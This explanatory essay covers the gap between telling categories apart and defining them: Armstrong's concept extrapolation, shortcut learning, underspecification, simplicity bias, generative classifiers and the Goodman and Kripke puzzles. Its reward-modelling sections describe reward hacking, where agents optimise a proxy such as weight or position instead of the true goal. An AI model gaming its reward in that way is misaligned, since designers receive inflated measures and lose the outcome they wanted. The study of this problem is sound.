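# Telling a Target Apart and Categorising It Correctly: Proxy Objectives, Goodhart's Law and Generalisation

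## What separates telling a thing apart from knowing its category?

A machine-learning system can pick out every dog in its training pictures without having learned what people mean by "dog". It may rely on some feature that all those dogs shared and nothing else in the pictures had. This rule fails when new pictures differ from the old ones in that respect, and people can't foresee the failure from the system's earlier results. The same problem arises when people give a system a goal in the form of a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. The proxy tracks what they want under ordinary conditions, but it tends to stop doing so once it becomes a target, a tendency usually called Goodhart's law.

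AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed calling such rules "distinctions" in *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* (2023). A distinction separates the members of a category from everything else within a given environment, but is not guaranteed to do so elsewhere.

His main example starts with someone who has only ever seen small black dogs, and has never seen another black animal or any other black object of about that size. Within that experience, "is it small and black?" is a perfect test for dogs. The person then encounters dogs of every size and colour, along with a lot of small black rocks. The old test misclassifies the rocks as dogs and fails to recognise white poodles.

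Some invented numbers show how badly the rule can fail. Suppose the first world contains 20 small black dogs and 500 other objects, none of them both small and black. The rule classifies all 520 correctly, so its accuracy is 100 percent. Then suppose we add 180 dogs of other sizes and colours and 300 small black rocks.

| Objects in the larger world | Number | Output of "small and black" | Correct? |
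| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small black dogs | 20 | dog | yes |
| Other dogs | 180 | not a dog | no |
| Black rocks | 300 | dog | no |
| Everything else | 500 | not a dog | yes |

The rule finds 20 of the 200 dogs. It returns "dog" 320 times, so about 6 percent of those answers are right. Overall accuracy drops to 52 percent, whereas answering "not a dog" to everything would score 80 percent. The rule is wrong on all 480 new objects, so all of its correct answers come from the old ones.

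Every new object in the example was chosen to be a conflict case, meaning an input on which the intended category and a rival rule that fitted the earlier examples give different answers. A real change of scene would also include many objects on which the two agree. If we add 10,000 green bushes, the same rule is right 96 percent of the time but still misses nine dogs in ten. High accuracy in a new environment is therefore weak evidence that the category carried over, unless somebody has checked how many conflict cases the environment contained.

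### Three kinds of definition, and something that is none of them

The person in the example would probably not be fooled by the rocks. Armstrong thinks people in this position would arrive at the usual idea of a dog without much trouble because, besides the rule, they already had a definition, although not a dictionary one.

Philosophers have argued about definitions since Plato's early dialogues, in which Socrates asks questions such as "What is piety?" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Definitions*, 2008). Armstrong identifies three kinds that matter for machine learning. An intensional definition states a concept in terms of other concepts, such as "bachelors are unmarried males". It covers new cases if one can already apply "unmarried" and "male" to them. An extensional definition lists every member of a category, such as all the countries in the European Union. It doesn't generalise,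 so a country that joins next year will be missing from the list.

The third kind is the ostensive definition, in which a teacher points at examples and the learner generalises from them. Armstrong holds that children learn concepts largely this way. A child sees some dogs and gains a decent grasp of "dog", which often lasts into adulthood without anyone putting it into words.

(The terms vary between writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Extensions and Intensions*, discusses extensional definition with the example of pointing at a stop sign, a red shirt and some blood to explain "red", which in Armstrong's vocabulary is ostensive. Here "extensional" means the complete list and "ostensive" means pointing.)

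Armstrong argues that ostensive definitions support ordinary inference well enough. Take "Socrates is human, humans are mortal, so Socrates is mortal". The first premise means that Socrates fits the examples of humans. The second means that, from what we have observed, the set of humans seems to lie mainly inside the set of mortal things. We can then conclude, while Socrates is still alive, that he is likely mortal. This conclusion lacks the certainty of the textbook syllogism, but people routinely make the same kind of inference about things like dogs and chairs.

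Pointing can also show a learner what is outside the category. Yudkowsky remarks that a strict teacher of "red" would also point to the sky and say "No". A reader commenting on Armstrong's post similarly observes that pointing to a dog in the street shows a child that the other things around it are not dogs. Training a classifier likewise uses examples from inside and outside the category. This partly explains how the dog rule arises. The first world had no small black rocks that someone could point at and say "No", so its examples of non-dogs ruled out many rules but not "small and black".

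A distinction, in Armstrong's sense, is enough to tell members of a category from non-members among the things at hand, but it does not define the category. The same commenter offers "green, leafy, tall things" as a distinction for trees. It works well in the local park but would fail in Fangorn, the forest in Tolkien's novels where some of the tree-like figures walk and talk.

Armstrong believes that much confusion about definitions comes from mistaking distinctions for definitions, and gives the Y chromosome as an example. It is a serviceable way to tell men from women, because having one correlates strongly with being male in the ordinary sense of the word. But he finds it useless as a definition of maleness, because it would imply that nobody before the twentieth century had any idea what maleness was. It would also misclassify birds. Armstrong says it would turn male birds into females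 and the reverse, but birds have a different pair of sex chromosomes and no Y, so the definition would actually imply that there are no male birds. People could tell cocks from hens long before genetics, and when the chromosome test contradicts their judgement about chickens, we reject the test.

### The formal version

In Armstrong's formal account, Ω is the universe of possible objects, and the environment E is the subset that someone expects to encounter. S is a smaller set of examples within E, such as the five dogs that the person in the story has met. S(E), the natural extension of S in E, is the category that the learner reaches by generalising from S to the whole environment. In the first world, S(E) is the set of all 20 small black dogs, including the 15 that the person has not met yet.

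The distinction for any set T inside E, written d(T, E), is the function that assigns 1 to every object in T and 0 to every other object in E. It is undefined for objects outside E. For example, d(S(E), E) assigns 1 to the 20 small black dogs and 0 to the 500 other things.

Next, enlarge the environment from E to E′. There are two ways to carry the old knowledge across:

- Extend the category. The five dogs now generalise to S(E′), which is all 200 dogs, and the distinction for that set is d(S(E′), E′).
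- Extend the distinction. Take d(S(E), E), the rule that worked before, and carry the rule itself over to the new objects. Call the result d′.

Armstrong's main claim is that the results can be very different. In symbols, it can happen that

d′ ≠ d(S(E′), E′).

Extending a category and then drawing a line around it can give a different result from drawing the line first and then extending it. With the invented numbers, the first order puts 200 objects inside the line and the second puts 320, with only 20 objects in both groups.

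A single example, such as the dogs, is enough to show that this can happen. It doesn't show how often the two routes lead to different results in practice, which depends on the learner and on how the environment changes.

Armstrong mentions a complication with d′ only in a parenthesis: a given category has exactly one distinction if we treat it as a function on E, but many if we treat it as an algorithm that computes the function. In the first world, "is it small and black?" and "does it bark?" are the same function because they give the same answer for each of the 520 objects. In the larger world they are different functions, and the barking rule would classify the poodles and the rocks correctly.

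So the old function does not determine how new objects are labelled. For 480 new objects, there are 2⁴⁸⁰ ways to assign zeros and ones, all consistent with a perfect score on E. A distinction therefore has a natural extension only relative to a particular procedure that computes it, and no test confined to E can reveal which procedure a system is using. Some distinctions carry over very well to new objects, but none is guaranteed to, and the person relying on one may have no way to know whether it will.

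The human concept of a dog also seems to be just some procedure in the head, one that happens to extend better than "small and black", but the contrast Armstrong needs is about what counts as a mistake. When "small and black" and the concept disagree about a poodle, people use the concept to correct the rule. They judge the concept in turn against the intended category, the set of things they mean by the word, including cases absent from the examples. Armstrong describes the natural extension as an attempt to carve reality at the joints. For simplicity, he assumes that there is only one such extension, but he grants that there could be many, and the question is disputed.

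He also concedes that people never really generalise from S alone. Someone with an otherwise normal upbringing who meets dogs for the first time will immediately recognise them as living, animate beings and apply everything they already know about such beings, including that they move by themselves and that today's dog is the same animal as yesterday's. People can also learn from statements, so someone who hears that larger dogs are more aggressive, and believes it, doesn't have to meet a large aggressive dog to learn this. With that much background knowledge, a person would never seriously consider a rock to be a dog, whatever its colour. A program that starts only from labelled pictures lacks this knowledge, and "small and black" may well be the easiest pattern for it to find.

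### Plato's man

Armstrong's other illustration is an ancient joke recorded by Diogenes Laertius in *Vitae philosophorum* (R. D. Hicks's 1925 edition). Plato had won applause for defining man as a featherless animal with two feet. Diogenes the Cynic (a different Diogenes) plucked a fowl, carried it into the lecture room and announced, "Here is Plato's man." As a result, "having broad nails" was added to the definition.

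*A Joke in Diogenes Laertius* (2007), a post on the blog Abandoned Footnotes, traces the phrase "featherless biped" to Plato's *Statesman* (266e), where the speakers repeatedly divide a class of animals in two until only humans remain. The phrase therefore began as a way of splitting a given collection of animals. It worked for that purpose because, among the creatures walking around Athens, the ones with two feet and no feathers were people.

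In Armstrong's reading, Plato had a distinction for humans in the typical Athenian environment, and he refined it after Diogenes attacked it with an adversarial example (an input constructed to break a rule). Armstrong takes the speed of the repair as evidence that neither version was a definition. Plato changed the wording without considering whether a plucked chicken might be human, because he already knew that it was not.

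The anecdote is weak historical evidence. Diogenes Laertius doesn't say who added the nails to the definition or how quickly, and Armstrong himself inserts an "allegedly". But readers can repeat the experiment on themselves. Nobody needs an argument to reject the chicken as a human, which would be odd if "human" meant "featherless biped" to them.

The patch excludes plucked chickens, but it is no better founded than the original. Athens must have had men who had lost a leg in battle. They were no longer bipeds, but presumably nobody concluded that they had stopped being human. One could patch the rule again to include them, and again for the next case, but each repair depends on somebody who already has the concept and can see that the rule is wrong. A system that had only the original rule would classify a plucked chicken as a man and could not detect the mistake.

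The chicken also differs from the black rocks because the rocks were already in the larger world before anyone applied a rule to them, whereas Diogenes made the plucked chicken when he already knew the rule.

### From dogs to trained systems

The person who sorts dogs from rocks is like a classifier in machine learning, a program that takes an input such as a picture and returns a label. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs labelled examples through the network and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. The training distribution is the process that supplies the examples. It determines what kinds of thing appear, how often, and which features appear together.

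The training distribution plays the same role as Armstrong's set E, but it also specifies how often each object appears. If one picture in a million shows a small black rock, the rock is in E, so "small and black" no longer counts as a distinction in the strict sense. But misclassifying the rock adds almost nothing to the training loss, so training does almost nothing to correct the error. In practice, a rule that is wrong only about very rare things can survive training just as well as one that is never wrong.

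Engineers usually test a classifier on examples they held back from training, which come from the same distribution as the training examples. A high score shows that the network has not merely memorised its training examples and has a distinction that works in E, but it doesn't show that the network has the category.

An input is out of distribution to the degree that it differs from the training data, either in kind or in how its features combine. In AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview for a podcast on AI risk research, Armstrong's examples range from a car in a new colour, which is plainly still a car, to a change in the basic picture of the world, as when relativity replaced Newtonian physics. He also describes a case in which each feature is familiar and only the combination is new. Every training image of a smiling person has the word "happy"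 written on it, and every image of an unsmiling person has "sad". A system can sort these images equally well by the face or by the text. An unsmiling face with "happy" written across it is a conflict case, because the two methods would classify it differently.

Armstrong says that neural networks typically go wrong out of distribution because they extend the distinction they learned, whereas people would have wanted them to extend the ostensive definition. He offers no measurements to support this, and "typically" is a strong claim, so experiments are needed to find out how often it holds.

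Unlike a classifier, which only returns labels, an agent takes actions that affect what it meets next. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, the agent receives a number called the reward as it acts, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Designers can seldom write down what they want from an agent as a formula, so they reward a proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes this with two functions, a true reward that expresses what the designers want and a proxy reward that the agent optimises. It uses the term reward hacking for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward.

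Developers can have a network learn the proxy instead of writing it by hand. A reward model is a network that learns to score outputs, usually from comparisons in which people choose the better of two outputs. The developers then use its score as the reward for training another system. In effect, this is an ostensive definition of "good output", because people point at examples and the network generalises from them.

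*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy in a way that comes very close to Armstrong's distinction. The definition starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that nobody has yet optimised against the proxy. For a driving agent, this could be the way people typically drive. A reward function is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. The two may differ by any amount in situations that the base policy reaches rarely or never. A proxy is therefore defined relative to a base policy, just as a distinction is defined relative to an environment.

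A distinction is perfect inside E, but a proxy only needs a positive correlation with its target there, so it can be quite unreliable even inside E. The definition also covers reward models, because a learned reward that generalises well within its training distribution should correlate with the true reward there. A reward model can pass every ordinary test of quality and still be a proxy, with nothing known about its scores outside that distribution.

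### The nail factory

Armstrong uses the example of a nail factory to move from classifiers to objectives. Suppose a planner cares about nail production and wants to know which factories are productive. Weighing each factory's output is a good way to find out. Again with invented numbers, one factory makes ten million 10-gram nails in a month, or 100 tonnes, and a badly run one makes a million of the same nails, or 10 tonnes. Weighing correctly identifies the more productive factory here, and would do so for almost any pair, because under ordinary conditions all factories make nails of roughly the sizes that carpenters use, so more weight means more nails.

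Then the planner makes weight the target and pays bonuses by the tonne. The manager of the bad factory can also reach 100 tonnes, without running it any better, by casting 100,000 spikes of a kilogram each. Measured output rises tenfold, but the number of nails a carpenter can use falls from a million to none.

The nail factory is a stock story about Soviet planning, and it may come more from a cartoon than from a real factory. The satirical magazine *Krokodil* once drew a plant that had met its plan with a single gigantic nail, hanging from a crane. The underlying problem was real, though. Soviet plants made steel sheet too thick because their plans measured output in tons, and Khrushchev complained about heavy chandeliers.

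In the terms above, the manager is the agent, the way of running the factory is the policy, and weight is the proxy. Ordinary production is the base policy, under which weight and usefulness go together. One-kilogram nails are conflict cases. They were always possible in Ω, but no factory had a reason to make them until the bonus was introduced, so they hadn't affected how well the scales worked. The person with the dogs had to travel to encounter black rocks, but the manager can make the equivalent without going anywhere, as Diogenes did with his chicken. Armstrong describes this as adding adversarial examples that move to a new environment.

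This is Goodhart's law, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives in its usual form: when a proxy becomes a target for optimisation, it ceases to be a good measure. The planner's mistake was to attach a bonus to the measure, not to choose it. An inspector who weighed the output without offering a bonus or telling the managers could have used weight to tell good factories from bad ones for years.

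## Why does training on correct labels so often produce the wrong rule?

The planner in the nail factory chose weight as the measure, but nobody chooses the rule that a network learns from labelled pictures. That rule can be wrong even when every label is correct, because correct labels usually fit more than one rule.

The images of people with "happy" or "sad" written across them each have two yes/no features: whether the face is smiling, and whether the text is "happy". The two always agree in training, so the training data covers only the first two rows of this table.

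| Smile? | Text is "happy"? | Training label | Face rule | Text rule | Needs both | Needs either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | happy | happy | happy | happy | happy |
| no | no | sad | sad | sad | sad | sad |
| yes | no | none | happy | sad | sad | happy |
| no | yes | none | sad | happy | sad | happy |

Four rules fit the training data perfectly and differ only in the last two rows. If someone labels one conflict case, a smiling face with "sad" written on it, as happy, that eliminates the text rule and the rule that needs both features. A label for the other conflict case would determine which of the two remaining rules is correct.

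If k kinds of input are unseen in training, 2ᵏ rules fit the training labels, and labelling one more kind halves that number. But k grows very quickly with the number of features that always agree in training, because n such features leave 2ⁿ − 2 combinations unseen. Three features leave 6 unseen combinations and 64 rules that fit. Ten leave 1,022 unseen combinations, and the number of rules that fit has 308 digits.

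Ten features is not many for an image. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes a very easy task in which every image shows either two handwritten zeros or two handwritten ones, stacked vertically. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of the top zero is enough to tell it from a one, as is almost any other piece of either digit, so the images contain hundreds of usable features.

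The features that matter depend on which images the system receives later. If it receives zeros above ones and ones above zeros, it needs to separate the top digit from the bottom one, and k is two again. If it receives digits whose left and right halves don't match, it needs a different split. Armstrong concludes that even unlabelled images are useful because they show which features can occur separately, but the images don't show which feature people meant.

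### Equal scores, different rules

Adding more training images of the same kinds doesn't reduce the number of rules that fit, and neither does the usual test on held-out examples. The error rate on a large enough held-out sample is guaranteed only to be close to the average error on new data from the same distribution. A kind of input that never occurs in that distribution doesn't affect that average, even if the network gets every example of it wrong.

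In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference.

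In an invented example, one epidemic has β = 0.2 and D = 10, and another has β = 0.6 and D = 2. Cases grow at a rate of 0.1 a day in both, and the two curves are indistinguishable for the first weeks. But the first epidemic peaks with about 15 percent of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5 percent. More precise case counts from the early weeks would hardly help distinguish them.

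D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in real networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common vision network, on ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. On the ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, the best and worst copies would have been about ten points apart. A copy's score on the ordinary images barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

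They repeated this with a larger network that Google had first trained on a much bigger collection of about 300 million images. It did far better on pixelated images, scoring 55.5 percent, but its copies still varied about eight times as much on them as on the ordinary test.

D'Amour and colleagues also made 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, and trained each to judge how similar two sentences are. All scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. The researchers checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each profession was 0.3 in some versions and 0.7 in others. So some versions relied on gender much more than others, although all were trained the same way.

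That spread helps to separate two causes of wrong rules. In some datasets, the wrong feature is the better predictor. D'Amour and colleagues cite a classifier for skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may reflect information that isn't in the rest of the picture, so a network has to use it to get the best possible score, and we'd expect every retrained copy to have the same defect. When copies of one network give different answers, it is more likely that several rules fit the data and something else determined which one each copy learned.

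### Why the simple rule tends to win

Copies of a network tend to learn the same kind of rule, so chance alone doesn't decide which rule they learn. Networks trained in the usual way strongly tend to find simple rules, which researchers call simplicity bias. Many see this as a virtue, with some reason, because most of the 2ᵏ rules that fit a dataset are arbitrary patchworks, and a learner with no preference among them would be hopeless on new data.

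In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) set out to measure the harm from simplicity bias. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the two classes, so fewer pieces meant a simpler feature. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four.

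In one experiment, researchers gave a network 250 features, each of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. One was simple and 249 were complex. After training, they scrambled some of the features to find out which ones the network was using. Its ability to tell the classes apart fell to chance when they scrambled the simple feature, but didn't change when they scrambled all 249 complex ones.

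They found the same thing with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit on top and a small photograph underneath, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. Four standard vision networks learned to classify these images perfectly from the digit, and swapping the photographs made no difference to their results. The networks didn't use the photographs even though cars and trucks can be told apart. One of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 percent accuracy when the researchers trained it on the photographs alone.

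Shah and colleagues also showed that networks can rely on a simple feature even when complex ones are more accurate, so simplicity is more than a tie-breaker between equally good features. They made a version in which the simple feature could predict only 95 percent of labels, while every complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still used the simple feature and scored about 95 percent on the test. When the researchers removed it, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100 percent.

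Part of the explanation is how training adjusts the weights. A classifier usually outputs a probability p for the correct label, and the standard loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p. Each example pushes the network's output toward the correct label with a strength proportional to 1 − p. This is 0.5 at the start, when the network is guessing between two labels, and 0.01 once some feature has raised p to 0.99. After the network has learned one feature that predicts the labels well, training therefore does little to teach it a more complex feature that takes longer to learn. In a simplified case, Shah and colleagues proved that the weights on the complex feature hardly move from their random starting values.

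These experiments use data that the researchers designed to have one simple feature and many complex ones, so they can't show how often ordinary data look like this. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute the reliance on semi-synthetic data to the lack of a general definition of a "feature". They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias under it, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. Simplicity bias can also do harm without an obvious wrong feature. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a network can do worse on one group than another, even with balanced data, because that group's examples are more complex for the network.

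Which rule is simple also depends on the network. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used at least three features to tell them apart: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. People would normally go by shape, but the network learned to use position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared in other positions.

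That network had a separate weight for each pixel, which makes position easy to use. A convolutional network, the usual design for images, applies the same detectors across the whole picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that it could not have relied on position. It would still have had to rely on either shape or pixel count.

Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it does well on held-out data from the training distribution but fails on data that differ from it. This is close to Armstrong's "distinction", except that a distinction may still work on the different data. Agents and animals take shortcuts too. Programs trained on the platform game CoinRun learned to run to the right instead of finding the coin. Geirhos and colleagues also repeat an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by seeing subtle differences in colour, but were actually smelling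 the paint.

### Snow, arms and tanks

The most famous examples of shortcuts in photographs are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. One is a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. It comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper about a method for explaining classifiers' predictions. The researchers gave it this flaw on purpose by hand-picking 20 training images in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

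One experiment tested whether people would notice a shortcut that had been deliberately planted in an image classifier. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong. Only 3 trusted it after seeing which parts of the images had driven the predictions. This is decent evidence that people can miss a shortcut, but the experiment didn't measure how often shortcuts arise when nobody plants them.

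The dumbbell example was an accident, and it is limited evidence. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started with images of random noise and adjusted them until a trained network classified them strongly as a given object. The images for "dumbbell" all included a muscular arm. They suggest that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without one.

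The pictures show that arms raised the score, but not that the network would classify an arm alone as a dumbbell. Mordvintsev and colleagues did not report showing it an arm alone or a dumbbell alone. If the two always appeared together in training, this case is like the table of happy faces, and the pictures fit a rule that requires both features as well as one that accepts either.

In an old story, an army classifier that was supposed to find tanks among trees learned to recognise the weather instead. The story is probably a legend, but Leask, Armstrong and Gorman reproduced the effect in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and used them to fine-tune CLIP, a vision model already trained on a very large set of captioned images. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set.)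 The fine-tuned model separated the training pictures perfectly, but the separation disappeared on pictures with less of this bias, because the model was relying on brightness. This shortcut was also planted, and the paper gives no accuracy figures. Still, CLIP learned the wrong rule even though its original training data presumably included tanks in all kinds of weather.

The husky experiment in "Why Should I Trust You?" used a planted shortcut, but the paper also reports one that nobody planted. A classifier trained on a standard collection of newsgroup posts to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity scored 94.0 percent on held-out posts. On 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, half on each, it scored 57.3 percent, where guessing would give 50. The posts contained headers and authors' names, which were very informative within the collection but useless outside it.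 Removing many such features by hand lowered the score on held-out posts to 88.6 percent and raised the score on web pages to 69.0. Anyone choosing between the two classifiers by their held-out scores would therefore have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar medical case. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the picture, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

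### Learning the boundary or the whole object

All these classifiers are discriminative. They learn p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x, which requires only the boundary between the classes. If snow is enough to separate wolves from huskies, a discriminative classifier can get a perfect score without learning anything about ears or fur.

A generative classifier learns p(x | y) instead, the probability of the whole input given the label. To do this well it has to model everything in the picture, including the animal. It then classifies a new picture with Bayes' rule,

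p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y),

which means choosing the label that makes the picture most probable, after allowing for how common each label is.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether this helps. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. They added many different samples of noise to a test image, had the model predict each sample under every possible label, and chose the label with the smallest average error. For text, they put the label in front of each comment and trained a small language model to predict the words that followed. To classify a new comment, they tried each label and chose the one that made the comment most probable.

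The table below covers five standard tests. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the background usually matches the bird. In CelebA, it is to tell whether a person is blond, and very few of the blond people are men. In CivilComments, it is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of particular groups of people can mislead the classifier. For these three tests, "shifted" means accuracy in the worst group, which is typically one where a shortcut, such as relying on the background, gives the wrong answer. Camelyon uses microscope slides from three hospitals for training and from a fourth for testing. FMoW uses satellite images, and its shifted score is for the worst region in a later period.

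| Test | Standard, familiar data | Standard, shifted | Best discriminative method, shifted | Generative, familiar data | Generative, shifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

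(All figures are percentages. The fourth column gives the best result among standard training and three methods that people have designed to counter shortcuts.)

The standard classifier had 32.2 percent accuracy on one group of Waterbirds images, worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing at random between the two labels. In that group, it was mostly going by the background.

The generative classifiers did best under shift on all five tests, and Li and colleagues checked several possible reasons. Larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds, so size wasn't the explanation. On CivilComments, they trained language models of identical design with each objective, and worst-group accuracy was 35.7 percent for the discriminative model and 61.4 percent for the generative one. Training the discriminative model to predict the text as well, without the label in front, made no difference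 (35.4 percent). They also measured how much each example changed the weights as training went on. In the discriminative model, the effect of examples that the shortcut got right soon faded almost to nothing, as cross-entropy would suggest, but in the generative model it didn't fade.

The advantage is uneven, though. On CelebA the generative classifier beats its best rival by a negligible half a point. On CivilComments it does better on the worst group, but its overall accuracy is almost 11 points lower. It is also slow. The image version makes 100 noise predictions for each label to classify one picture in a two-way task, and Li and colleagues call the amount of computation impractically high.

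The results suggest that in 2025 ordinary classifiers still had the problem from 2020. Li and colleagues judge that the only approach that has made significant progress is training on data so varied that hardly anything is out of distribution. Large vision and language models benefit from this, but it may not protect a model that someone later fine-tunes on a narrow dataset, as the tank classifier shows. In a preliminary comparison, Li and colleagues took a network already trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on CelebA. It did better than one trained from scratch, but most of the gap to the generative classifier remained. Their models have at most a few hundred million weights, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so we can't assume the percentages hold for current chatbots.

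Li and colleagues also examined a toy problem in which they controlled every feature. The intended feature predicted the label perfectly, and the shortcut was right 90 percent of the time. A simple generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, whereas a discriminative one needed thousands. Then they made the intended feature noisier. By itself it would still have been right about 95 percent of the time, more often than the shortcut, but the generative method now did worse than the discriminative one on both familiar and shifted data. They conclude that generative classifiers favour whichever features agree with the label most consistently.

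Consistency is a good guide only if the shortcut sometimes fails in training. It failed one time in ten in the toy problem, and CelebA contains a few blond men, so both datasets included examples that separated the shortcut from the correct rule, and the generative classifier made better use of them. Camelyon is harder to explain this way, because no training slides came from the fourth hospital. Perhaps the first three hospitals differed enough to show which features were peculiar to each. But when two features always occur together in training, as with the happy and sad faces, they are equally consistent. A generative classifier would learn both the smile and the lettering in detail, and its training labels would not determine how it should classify a smiling face marked "sad".

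## Is there a correct way to extend a category to new cases?

Most people would say that the smiling face marked "sad" is happy, so a classifier that goes by the lettering is wrong by the standard of what people meant. But people also learned what "happy" means from a limited number of examples, and several philosophers have argued that past examples don't determine how anyone should classify the next case. If they are right, it is unclear what we mean when we say a system extended a category incorrectly.

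### Green or grue

Nelson Goodman posed one version of the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), using emeralds. Choose some future date t. An object is "grue" if somebody examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and every one is also grue. The same evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but these predict different colours for the first emerald that somebody digs up after t. (No emerald has to change colour, although readers often think so. A stone that someone examined before t and found to be green stays green, and it also stays grue.)

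Goodman argued that whether a word's definition has to mention a date depends on which words we start with. "Grue" looks contrived to us because its definition mentions a date, t. "Bleen" means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date.

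We can't choose between the two words on the evidence alone, so we need another basis. Goodman preferred predicates that people had already used in successful predictions, such as "green".

One reply to Goodman is that the world already contains natural kinds, and that good predicates pick them out. Water is the usual example. In 1700 nobody knew that water was H₂O, but a clear liquid with some other composition would still not have been water, and chemists later learned how to show this. The right answer here doesn't depend on anyone's labels. The reply also works fairly well for dogs, with common descent in place of chemical composition. But no hidden composition unites all chairs, all usable nails or all helpful answers, and people group these things by what they want from them.

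### Plus or quus

In Goodman's puzzle, everyone knows what "green" and "grue" mean and only has to choose between them. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises doubts about meaning itself. Kripke invents a function called "quus", which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes as

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that this person always meant quus by "+", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so the answer should be 5. All the sums they have done before fit both functions. They never told themselves that 68 + 57 was 125. They only intended to go on using the same rule, and the sceptic is asking which rule that was.

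They might answer that they learned a procedure, such as counting two heaps together. But they have only counted small heaps, so the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. They might also say that they were always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that a disposition determines what someone will answer, including their mistakes. A disposition therefore can't be what makes an answer correct. This objection applies directly to trained networks. Engineers can run a classifier on a picture of a black rock to find out what it will answer, but that doesn't establish whether the answer is right.

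Words for ordinary objects have the same problem. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, gives Kripke's example of someone who sees a table at the base of the Eiffel Tower for the first time. Their earlier uses of "table" are compatible with a rule that makes an exception for tables there. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic attacks the view that facts about what a speaker meant in the past determine which later uses are correct.

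Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that there is no such fact about a person alone, and turns to shared practice. We say that people mean addition by "+" if their answers generally agree with everyone else's, and we correct them when they don't. Wright (1984) grants that this can support a "thinner" notion of correct use. But he holds that the community does no better than the individual if we want something more objective. The community has also done only a finite number of sums. If everybody began answering 5, agreement alone would give us no grounds for calling them wrong.

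The thinner notion is still enough to criticise the dog classifier, because everyone who uses the word "dog" would correct a child who applied it to a rock. But this notion doesn't settle cases where users of a word disagree, or cases that none of them has considered.

### What the frog detects

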